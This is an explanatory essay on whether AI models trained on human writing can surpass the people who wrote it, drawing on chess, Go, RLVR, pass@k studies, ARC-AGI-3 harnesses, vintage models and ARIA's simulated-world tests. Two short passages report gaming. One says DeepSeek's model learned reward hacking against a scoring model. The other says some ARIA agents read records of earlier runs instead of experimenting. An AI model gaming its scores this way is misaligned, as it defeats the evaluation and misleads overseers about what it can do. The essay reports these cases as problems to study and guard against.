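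In the denoising test, every expert knew a random 20 percent of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the others. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, because about 20 experts agreed on the truth about each fact while the errors of the other 80 were spread over many alternatives. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to the experts' own 20 percent, as the first theorem predicts.

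The selection test divided the facts into 5,000 fields. An expert wrote down each fact from a field with probability *αs* + (1 − *α*), where *s* is the expert's accuracy in that field. At *α* = 0.9, an expert wrote down every fact from a field they knew perfectly and one in ten from a field they knew nothing about. Abreu and colleagues tried values of *α* from 0.8 to 1, and the model's accuracy rose as experts kept more to the fields they knew. With enough experts, the model answered almost every question correctly, even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts.

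For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both by selection only if

E[(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)(*g*ₐ − *g*_b)] > 0,

where *r* is an expert's reward on a question and *g* is the probability that the expert is the one who wrote about it. In other words, the expert who writes more about a question must, on the whole, be the one who answers it better. Cunningham names astrology, conspiracy theories and partisan politics as subjects where the people who write most may know least. When he asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos in October 2023, it listed them as though they were facts.

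A training method can also estimate which people are reliable. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, had a program learn a task from several people while estimating how skilled each person was at each stage of it. They report that the program can outperform the best of the people it learned from. The method also beat competing training methods in 21 of 23 tests, which included robot control and chess.

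### Combining what different people know

Denoising and selection need someone who already knows the answer, at least some of the time. Cunningham gives a mathematical example in which nobody does, which can be adapted to restaurant prices. Ann knows that a meal with wine and dessert costs 30 euros, and that it costs 22 without the wine. Ben knows the full price too, and that the meal costs 25 without the dessert. Neither can work out what the main course costs by itself. A model that has learned from both can work out that the wine costs 8 and the dessert 5, so the main course costs 17. This assumes that the prices simply add up, which they wouldn't if the restaurant gave a discount on the full meal.

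Abreu and colleagues call this third process skill generalisation. They tested it with questions that required combining two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film had won. In the test questions, one expert knew who wrote the film and another knew about the award. The training data contained both facts separately, along with up to 80,000 examples that combined two facts known to a single expert.

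| Method | Accuracy on questions no single expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Shortcut: name the commonest answer of the right kind | about 20% |
| Model answers directly | 34% |
| Model answers directly, after training on varied wordings of the single facts | 37% |
| Model first names the linking item, such as the screenwriter | over 60% |

The model, a one-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2, had learned almost all of the individual facts but had difficulty combining them without writing anything down. Naming the screenwriter first turns one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could answer. Abreu and colleagues note that the written step therefore reduces generalisation to selection.

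They also offer a theory of why a model would learn to combine facts. It could memorise every joined fact separately, or store the single facts and learn one procedure for joining them. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should learn the procedure once the number of joined examples exceeds the number of single facts plus an allowance for the complexity of the procedure itself. The experiment had 80,000 joined examples and 54,500 single facts, yet the model answered only 34 percent of the new questions directly. Either the allowance is large or training favours simplicity less than the theory assumes.

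Real language models may do something similar with languages. Cunningham suggests that a model could translate between two languages that no living person speaks in common, though he did not know of a confirmed case. He also cites a 2021 study in which GPT-3 did fairly well in Catalan, which made up 0.02 percent of its training text. The model could therefore probably answer in Catalan some questions whose answers no Catalan speaker knew. This would combine existing knowledge, as in the case of the unnoticed link between a drug and a disease. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover discovering skills that none of the sources had.

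### Different priors and tacit knowledge

Two people can draw different conclusions from the same data because they start with different expectations, or priors. A model's priors come from its design and training procedure, and Cunningham argues that they may sometimes suit the data better than a person's. A model trained on centuries of astronomical records might find a cycle that no astronomer had noticed.

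The wording of the prompt would then matter. Cunningham compares the prompt "Q: where will Venus be on June the 16th?" with an unfinished record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". The first calls for what a person would answer, including the person's mistaken theory, while the second calls for what an observer would see. A model could therefore give a better forecast in reply to the second. Cunningham had no clear example of a language model surpassing people in this way. He mentions research going back to the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas outperformed clinicians who judged cases from a few measurements, but those formulas learned from outcomes, not from human writing.

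His last mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't state. Most people find it easier to recognise an attractive poster than to design one. Suppose a poster has 20 features with two options each, such as a red or blue background. There are then 1,048,576 possible posters. A person could judge any one of them but would never have time to judge them all. A model that has learned to predict the person's judgments can search the whole set and find a poster the person likes better than anything they would have made.

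The best evidence Cunningham found was a study by Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 percent of the time. He doubts that the comparison was fair, because the human writers may not have been trying to meet the raters' standards. Training on ratings also goes beyond pure imitation.

Imitation can also lose knowledge. In Cunningham's model, a computer that learns from people's writing will generally do worse than they do on what they observed but didn't write down. An experienced nurse, for example, may notice that a patient is getting worse before any measurement changes, but may never record the signs.

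### Predicting what the writer could not

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it, so training continues to reward improvement long after a model can do everything the author did. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's author chooses 89 and 97 and multiplies them to get 8,633. A model reading from left to right reaches 8,633 first and must factor it to predict what comes next. For large primes, this is far beyond any known method, and Yudkowsky does not expect language models to manage it.

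Much ordinary writing, like the hospital report, requires the model to forecast what the author only had to observe. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the researchers may not have foreseen. A news story reports events that surprised the reporter. Yudkowsky extends the argument to mistakes. Someone who can predict exactly which errors a friend will make, and could imitate the friend on stage, need not be prone to those errors.

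*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws of their motion. An AI trained to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal would score better if it could work out when Mars would appear to reverse its course across the sky. Training would reinforce whatever helped the AI make such forecasts, whether or not Brahe could have made them himself. The page adds that current language models do not seem to be "quite there yet".

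An experiment with simulated planets shows that a model can forecast well without understanding what it forecasts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that was trained on orbits and accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. To test whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers had it predict the forces on the planets and searched for a formula that fitted those predictions, but the formula they found made no physical sense. An AI trained on Brahe's journal might therefore predict the position of Mars better than Brahe did without getting any closer to Newton's laws.

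Models surpassed people at predicting text years ago. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages from the web. The participants were right 29 percent of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56 percent. Even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent. Part of the gap may reflect people's unfamiliarity with tokens, since it narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

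Those same models wrote worse than people did, so skill at predicting text does not guarantee skill at writing it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better because they store more general knowledge than a person, and that a good predictor may still plan badly. Cunningham raises a related problem with long texts, which is that a model always continues human writing in training but continues its own output in use. One odd sentence can lead it into a situation its training text never covered, where further mistakes become more likely.

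Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post made a similar distinction. They accepted that the training task has no ceiling at human level but disputed his claim that it is harder than being human, because its difficulty ranges from easy, for moderately good prediction, to impossible, for perfect prediction. Even if a task rewards superhuman ability, a particular model may not acquire it. Yudkowsky points out that a model gets a limited number of processing steps for each word, even when a person spent hours on the passage. This limit makes the task harder, but it also makes the model more likely to produce a rough guess.

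### Asking for a person who does not exist

In March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, about the objection that an imitator cannot surpass its sources. Sutskever replied that one could ask a sufficiently capable model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but he argued that the model could extrapolate from ordinary people, because to predict their words well it must have learned how thoughts, feelings and ideas produce behaviour, and it could apply that knowledge to a new combination of traits. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". In a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang the same month, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described text as a projection of the world.

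A small version of the idea works in chess. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports a pattern in a chess model's internal activity that corresponded to the players' skill. Strengthening the pattern made the model play as stronger players would. In games that began from random positions, its win rate against a weak version of Stockfish rose by up to 2.6 times. From the normal starting position, it rose only slightly. This is probably because random positions look like the work of bad players, so the model had been predicting bad moves. The adjustment brought out skill the model already had, and Sutskever's proposal requires more than that.

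Zhang and colleagues mention a closer parallel, a system called Decision Transformer, which learned from recorded attempts at a task and their scores. Its users could then ask for a higher score than any in the records and sometimes get it. Decision Transformer had numerical scores to extrapolate from, but human writing seldom comes with a reliable score for insight. Ordinary novelists also invented many of the geniuses in it, so a model asked to continue a genius's speech may reproduce a novelist's idea of how a genius sounds.

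Sutskever's proposal depends on how well models generalise beyond their data, and he has since emphasised that they do this poorly. One part of his second interview with Patel, published on 25 November 2025, is headed "Why humans generalize better than models". He also said in that interview that an age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that another age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

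### How far each mechanism goes

Cunningham holds that an imitator can surpass people in the weak, medium and strong senses by reducing noise and combining specialists, but needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge to surpass them in the super-strong sense. The evidence for these two groups of mechanisms is very uneven.

| Mechanism | Most demanding sense it can generally reach | Best evidence |
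|---|---|---|
| Removing scattered errors | Strong | Chess models capped at 1000 and 1300 that both reached about 1500; over 80% accuracy from experts who each knew 20% |
| Following whoever knows | Strong, and at best a tie in the super-strong sense | Near-perfect answers about an invented world |
| Combining different people's knowledge | Super-strong | 34% on questions no expert could answer, and over 60% with a written step |
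| Better priors, including forecasts of recorded outcomes | Super-strong | Accurate orbits, but a meaningless law of force |
| Using tacit knowledge | Super-strong | Summaries that raters preferred 70% of the time, in a doubtful comparison |
| Extrapolating to an imaginary expert | Super-strong | Chess models that played better after an adjustment, without surpassing their sources |

Cunningham's division has exceptions. If two people estimate a 10-metre length as 8 and 12 metres, their average is exactly right and beats both of them on that question. The same happens with the two chess players who each find the best move 45 percent of the time. If they choose independently, at least one finds it 70 percent of the time, while the vote finds it every time, so the vote beats both players in the other 30 percent of cases. Such cases become rarer as the number of people grows, because in a large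 crowd somebody is usually right.

The super-strong result in the experiment with invented facts also compares the model only with the simulated experts who wrote its training data. A person who read the paragraphs about the film and the award could answer the question too. The model has little advantage over such a reader when there are only two paragraphs to read, but it trained on 6 million, more than anyone can read.

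## What do scale, practice with feedback and tools add to imitation?

The arguments for the source limit describe a model that has only learned to predict human writing. Developers have since trained far larger models on far more text, which weakens the assumption behind the blurry-JPEG comparison that a model keeps only a rough copy of its texts. They have also had models practice on problems that a computer can mark, so training no longer rewards only agreement with what people wrote, as the matching argument requires. Software tools now give models information beyond their training text, so the assumption behind the information argument, that a model has nothing else to go on, no longer holds.

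### Larger models and more text

More data, parameters or computing power cannot change the unpredictability of the text, H(*Q*), and reduce only the model's divergence from it. The reduction follows a power law, so with an amount of data *N* the penalty is roughly

H(*Q*) + *c* / *N*^*b*,

where researchers estimate *c* and *b* from smaller training runs. Suppose that ten times as much text halves the divergence. If it starts at 0.40, three tenfold increases bring it to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Each increase gains half as much as the one before and needs ten times as much text.

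The economist Scott Sumner made a similar point on Econlib in November 2024. He wrote that someone who had absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not know ten times as much economics after reading a hundred, and probably not even twice as much. He cited a Bloomberg report that an OpenAI model known internally as Orion had fallen short of the company's hopes. The writer Gwern replied in the comments that returns had diminished from the start, and that developers had used the known power laws to plan their models. He thought the reports mattered only if the new models had done worse than those laws predicted.

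The supply of text is a separate limit. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents a debate between an invented sceptic and an invented believer. The sceptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more text than seemed to exist. Gwern thought the shortage was less severe, because developers had trained on a few million books and he estimated that Google Books held a few hundred million.

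Progress continued after those exchanges. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard version of the test in September 2026.

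Such jumps are compatible with diminishing returns. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes the task 0.6 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it finishes 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 90 percent of the time. Small gains in reliability can look like a sudden new ability. We also cannot tell from the scores how much scale contributed, because developers change both the size and the training methods between models.

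Lower prediction error does not by itself make a model better than people, since a perfect predictor would reproduce their mistakes. The penalty for prediction errors also counts every token equally. If a 500-token proof depends on one token, raising that token's probability from 10 to 90 percent makes the proof far more likely to work but lowers the average penalty by only 0.0044. Slightly better guesses about the author's punctuation could lower it as much.

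### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, began by imitating people. Its developers first trained it to copy the moves in 100,000 games by strong amateurs, then had it play against itself, according to Quanta Magazine (2017). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only from self-play. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the world champion, Google DeepMind (2017) announced.

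*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes the method. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search program uses those suggestions to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the search's moves and the game's eventual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger. Quanta Magazine reports that after three days the program had found advanced strategies unknown to human players.

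AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can outperform people without learning from human examples. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Go has two features that help a program learn this way. The rules determine the winner easily and without error. And even when both sides move at random, somebody wins, so the first games already contain examples of winning and losing. A program that typed random letters would practically never produce a valid proof for a checker to reward. Language models therefore need to imitate human writing first, to raise their chance of success above almost zero.

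### Practice with a checker

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a language model this way. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), itself claims that copying human reasoning caps a model at the level of the human examples. The company therefore took a pre-trained model and went straight to reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked solutions. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Each training step of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, ran as follows:

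1. The computer chose 32 questions, and the current model wrote 16 answers to each.
2. A program marked the answers. In mathematics it compared the final result with a known solution, and in coding it ran the submitted program on test cases. Answers also earned a reward for following a set format.
3. The training procedure compared each answer's reward *r* with the rewards of the other answers to the same question, by calculating *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.
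4. It then adjusted the model's parameters to make answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely, within limits on how far the model could move.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, then ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an *A* of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is right, its *A* is 3.87, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all 16 are wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

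DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Choosing each answer by a vote among many attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. Both improved scores are above the human competitors' average, so the model surpassed people in the weak sense.

The model's answers also grew longer during training. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one stage it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often. Nobody had shown it examples of this behavior. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released product, DeepSeek-R1, the company brought back human-style examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly lowered the model's accuracy.

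People still supplied the questions and the answer key, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero practised on problems that somebody had already solved. But the key contained only final answers, so the model had to find a method for reaching each one, and the scoring did not favour methods a person would use.

### Does practice create ability or bring it out?

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability

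1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Researchers average this over a set of problems and call the result pass@*k*.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | 2% | 28% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 200 attempts, and four times on average. A checker can pick out the correct solutions, and training can make them more common. Patel's believer imagined the success rate rising from 1 in 100 to 10 and then 90, after which developers would set harder problems. This arithmetic applies only to repeated attempts at a single problem. A model that scores 2 percent across many problems may solve the same 2 percent every time, in which case further attempts would add nothing.

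Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning adds any ability by using pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. They compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

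A made-up pair of problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves one problem half the time and the other 2 percent of the time. Training raises the success rate to 100 percent on the easier problem and lowers it to zero on the harder one. The average score on one attempt rises from 26 to 50 percent. With 200 attempts at each problem, the base model's average chance of solving a problem at least once is 99 percent, while the trained model's stays at 50 percent.

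Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already tended to produce the kinds of solutions the trained models gave. They read samples of the base models' reasoning to check that the models had not merely guessed the right answers, and found at least one sound solution to most of the hard problems they examined. They concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's answers, did better, raising the weaker model's score at every number of attempts they tried.

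Liu and colleagues disagreed. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) summarises their 2025 paper, known as ProRL, as arguing that longer training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) retested evidence from both sides. Four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had relied on appeared to fall behind their base models at between 25 and 74 attempts. Three of these results could have been due to chance, and the fourth was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Limits on answer length had also distorted comparisons of this kind. In one test, the base model ran out of space in 31 percent of its answers, compared with 12 percent for a trained model.

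Yang then gave the models more space and 1,060 competition problems that had not appeared in one of the main training sets. The ProRL model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, led its base model by 11.4 percentage points with one attempt per problem but trailed it by 2.1 points with 128 attempts. Another model of that size showed the same pattern, while two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. These results count equally against ProRL's claim, as applied to its own small model, and the idea that such losses are a general law.

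The effect of training varied widely between problems, which the averages don't show. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Yang traced the overall loss to 2 or 3 percent of the problems the base model could solve. On these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Other problems of similar difficulty became several times easier.

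Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems in the same way. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number stopped being solvable. Late training was mostly harmful. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, the average score on one attempt rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, but the score over 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

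In a further experiment, the model was trained only on problems where all eight practice answers were wrong. The scoring penalised wrong answers, so the model could still learn by making its failed attempts less likely. On difficult tests, its score over 256 attempts rose above the base model's. This is some of the best evidence that training can create new ability, but sampling cannot distinguish a new ability from one the base model already had and very rarely showed. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77 percent of the time.

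Studies of models' internals have not settled the matter either. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but had one by the end. Both findings can be true because they concern different parts of a model.

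*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests distinguishing between preserving rare solutions, strengthening common ones and discovering new ones. According to the paper, ordinary training with a checker mainly strengthens common solutions, while discovering new ones requires something else, such as search, tools, a stronger teacher or problems that gradually get harder. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes the last of these. If a model never solves the hard problems, practice on easier ones may enable it to solve the hard ones sometimes.

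This dispute compares a trained model with its own base model, not with people. Suppose Yue and colleagues are right that practice only makes rare answers common. If a base model would write a correct proof of an unsolved problem once in 10,000 attempts, using a checker to find it would still yield a proof no person had written. Their result would show that models cannot surpass their sources only if the base model's rare outputs stayed within human knowledge, and pass@*k* does not test that.

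### Training on a model's own output

A checker also changes what happens when a model learns from text it wrote itself. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained on the output of earlier models degrade over generations, an effect called model collapse. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each new model learns only from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the first 1,000 mentions the disease. In that case, a model that copied those documents exactly would not mention it, and neither would any later model trained the same way.

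Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse comes from throwing the human text away. When they added each generation's output to the original data, the error stayed bounded. Zenil and colleagues give a simple formula for the role of outside data. If outside data make up a share *α*ₛ of the training material in generation *s*, the part of an initial error that remains after *t* generations is

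(1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂) … (1 − *α*ₜ).

With a constant share of 10 percent, about 35 percent of the error remains after ten generations. The error can keep falling even if the share shrinks towards zero. If the share is a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, a tenth of the error remains after nine generations. The formula leaves out the random losses in the disease example, but it shows why we cannot tell whether models will collapse just from how much web text is machine-written.

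Keeping human data in the training set only prevents decline, whereas filtering a model's solutions with a checker can make the next model better than the last. If a model solves a problem 2 percent of the time and a perfect checker discards the failures, the next model trains only on correct solutions, even though the model that produced them was usually wrong.

The result depends heavily on the checker's accuracy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of them along with 5 percent of the wrong ones. It then accepts 49 wrong answers, so only 29 percent of the new training material is correct. If it accepted only 0.1 percent of the wrong ones, 95 percent of the material would be correct. On harder problems, fewer attempts are right, so the checker's mistakes make up a larger share of what it accepts.

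Zenil and colleagues conclude that models have made proposals easy to produce, so the difficulty now lies in deciding which to keep. When the same family of models both writes and grades the answers, a rising score may mean only that the models agree with one another more.

### Tools

A search engine can return reports of events that happened after training ended, and a proof verifier checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones. An experiment can supply a fact that no text contained, so the data-processing inequality no longer limits the system to the information in its training text.

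Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, shows how a language model and a checker work together. It writes mathematics in Lean, a formal language in which software can verify every line. The system searches for a proof, Lean accepts or rejects it, and training on the accepted proofs improves the next search. In this respect it resembles AlphaGo Zero, which learned from games instead of theorems. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people had translated them into Lean. Some solutions took days, far longer than contestants get.

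AlphaEvolve, from 2025, improves computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores it, for instance by measuring its speed. Language models propose changes, the computer runs each new version, and the system stores the best ones as new starting points. This can work even if most of the proposed changes are bad, provided the scoring program gives the good ones higher scores.

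*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this pattern a refinement loop and describes it as the defining theme of the 2025 competition. The system repeatedly revises a program for one particular task in response to feedback. Unlike practice during training, this need not change the model's parameters. The finished program may be far better than anything the model could have written in one attempt.

### One model, two scores

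ARC-AGI-3 shows how much depends on the software around a model. Its games come with no instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, connected GPT-6 Astra to the games through two harnesses, which are programs that pass information between a model and its task. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter, which used features OpenAI had built for its models, kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condensed long histories to make them fit.

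| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

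OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its finding.

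Some coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but those scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent, so the model had improved a great deal, and the other harness raised Astra's score much further. A low score doesn't by itself prove a model's limits, because it may depend on what the harness let the model remember. Reports of the 99.9 percent should likewise name both the model and the harness.

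With the Adapter and the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of the levels. The players were about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not chosen for skill at puzzles, so the comparison is with typical people rather than the best players. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that let it run code, which the human players did not have. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to plan routes, handle combat, predict patrols and check its predictions against what happened.

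These games are relevant to the source limit because Astra learned about each one by playing it. But the games follow fixed rules and have definite endings. ARC Prize says that they lack the complexity of the real world, and that the result does not show that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

### Work that no program can mark

For general requests, which have no answer key, DeepSeek trained a second model to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers. Another DeepSeek model had judged which answer in each pair was better. In the final stage of training, DeepSeek used these scores for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking, in which the model learns to raise its score without giving better answers. The company had avoided using a scoring model for mathematics and coding for the same reason.

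Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* similarly contrasts mathematics and code, where software can verify an answer, with people's reading preferences, which are subjective. Patel's believer thought that models could still teach themselves in subjective areas because judging an answer is easier than writing one. That is often true when an essay has an obvious flaw, but a judge who shares the writer's mistake will miss it, as with the chess players who had all learned the same wrong move from a book.

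Many professions fall between these cases, because software can check part of the work. A program can confirm that the cases a lawyer cites exist and that the quotations match, but not that the argument is fair to the other side or that a judge should accept it. A newsroom can automatically check names and dates, but not whether a story deserved the front page. A model trained on the checkable parts may become very reliable at them while its judgment on the rest stays close to what its raters already believed.

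Other work has a true answer, but it comes late or only once. A government that changes its pension system may learn after thirty years whether the change worked, and it will never see how the alternative would have turned out. Neither a person nor a machine can make sixteen attempts at such a question and have them marked within minutes.

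## Have AI systems found out anything their sources did not know?

When a language model answers a hard question, the answer may already have been in its training text. This is difficult to rule out for a model trained on much of the web, because nobody can search all that text for every possible wording of the answer. Researchers can avoid the problem by training a model only on text from before a known discovery, inventing a world with laws that nobody has written about, or posing a problem that nobody has solved.

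### Models trained on the past

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed what he called an Einstein test. Developers would train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Researchers today know the right answer, which would be missing from the model's sources.

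A vintage model is trained only on text from before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present the largest one they know of. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. General relativity predates 1931, so talkie cannot take Hassabis's test. Its developers suggest later targets, such as a helicopter patent from 1935, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a 1942 patent for the process behind photocopying. They do not report that talkie has reinvented any of these.

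They did test whether vintage models could learn to write computer programs, which did not exist in 1930. Each model was given a few examples in the programming language Python and then had 100 attempts at each problem. Larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones, but all of them did far worse than similar models trained on the web. Every correct solution was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example.

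The most interesting success involved a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "hfy". The prompt included the encoding program, and the model wrote the decoding program by changing one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The evidence is weak, because a model that mostly copied the example and occasionally altered a symbol could also find the answer in 100 attempts. People had also been decoding such ciphers for centuries, so the model applied an old idea in a new notation.

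Talkie's failures don't tell us much about larger models. Its text came from scanned pages full of transcription errors. In a controlled comparison, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. A twin of talkie trained on modern web text did better on average, even after the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two were close on language and basic numeracy.

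Old text will remain scarce even with better scanning. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion historical tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less text. If a vintage model fails the Einstein test, we may be unable to tell whether it lacked inventiveness or had too little training text.

A success could be misleading too. The developers filtered out documents containing anachronisms, but talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through a modern document with the wrong date, or through a recent introduction to an old book. A single misdated physics textbook could supply general relativity. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, also influenced the conversational version of talkie by judging its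 answers during training. The prompt itself can give the answer away if a researcher asks whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time.

### Simulated worlds with invented laws

ARIA, a British agency that funds research, avoided leaks from history by making up the laws itself. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. An AI system called Albert had between three and six instruments in each world and up to 24 hours to experiment. It began with some general measurements and then repeated a cycle:

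1. One part of the system proposed several hypotheses and an experiment for each.
2. Another part chose the most useful hypothesis to test, or decided that the theory was complete.
3. A third part ran the experiment and recorded the result.

ARIA ran Albert with several language models and has published partial results for two of them.

| World | Rules found with GPT-5.5 | Rules found with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
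|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | all but one | all |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | at most 3 of 5 in each | at most 3 of 5 in each |

The scoring was generous. ARIA gave each model three runs in each world and counted only the best. A model that found every rule in 40 percent of its runs would get full marks 78 percent of the time. ARIA did not deduct marks for wrong rules, so a theory with many guesses could score well. Gemini and GPT models judged the submitted theories, and people checked many of the results. In early runs, some agents looked through the records of previous attempts instead of experimenting, so ARIA isolated later runs from one another.

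Even with these reservations, the results are evidence against the idea that a model can only fill in between examples it has read. Albert used new information from the instruments to find rules that its training text did not contain. But the invented rules may have been combinations of familiar ingredients. ARIA has not published them, to keep them out of future training data, and it worries that worlds built with a model's help might favour models. It also gave no results for people on the same task, so the test does not show that a model surpassed anyone, even in Cunningham's weak sense.

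### The Navier–Stokes equations

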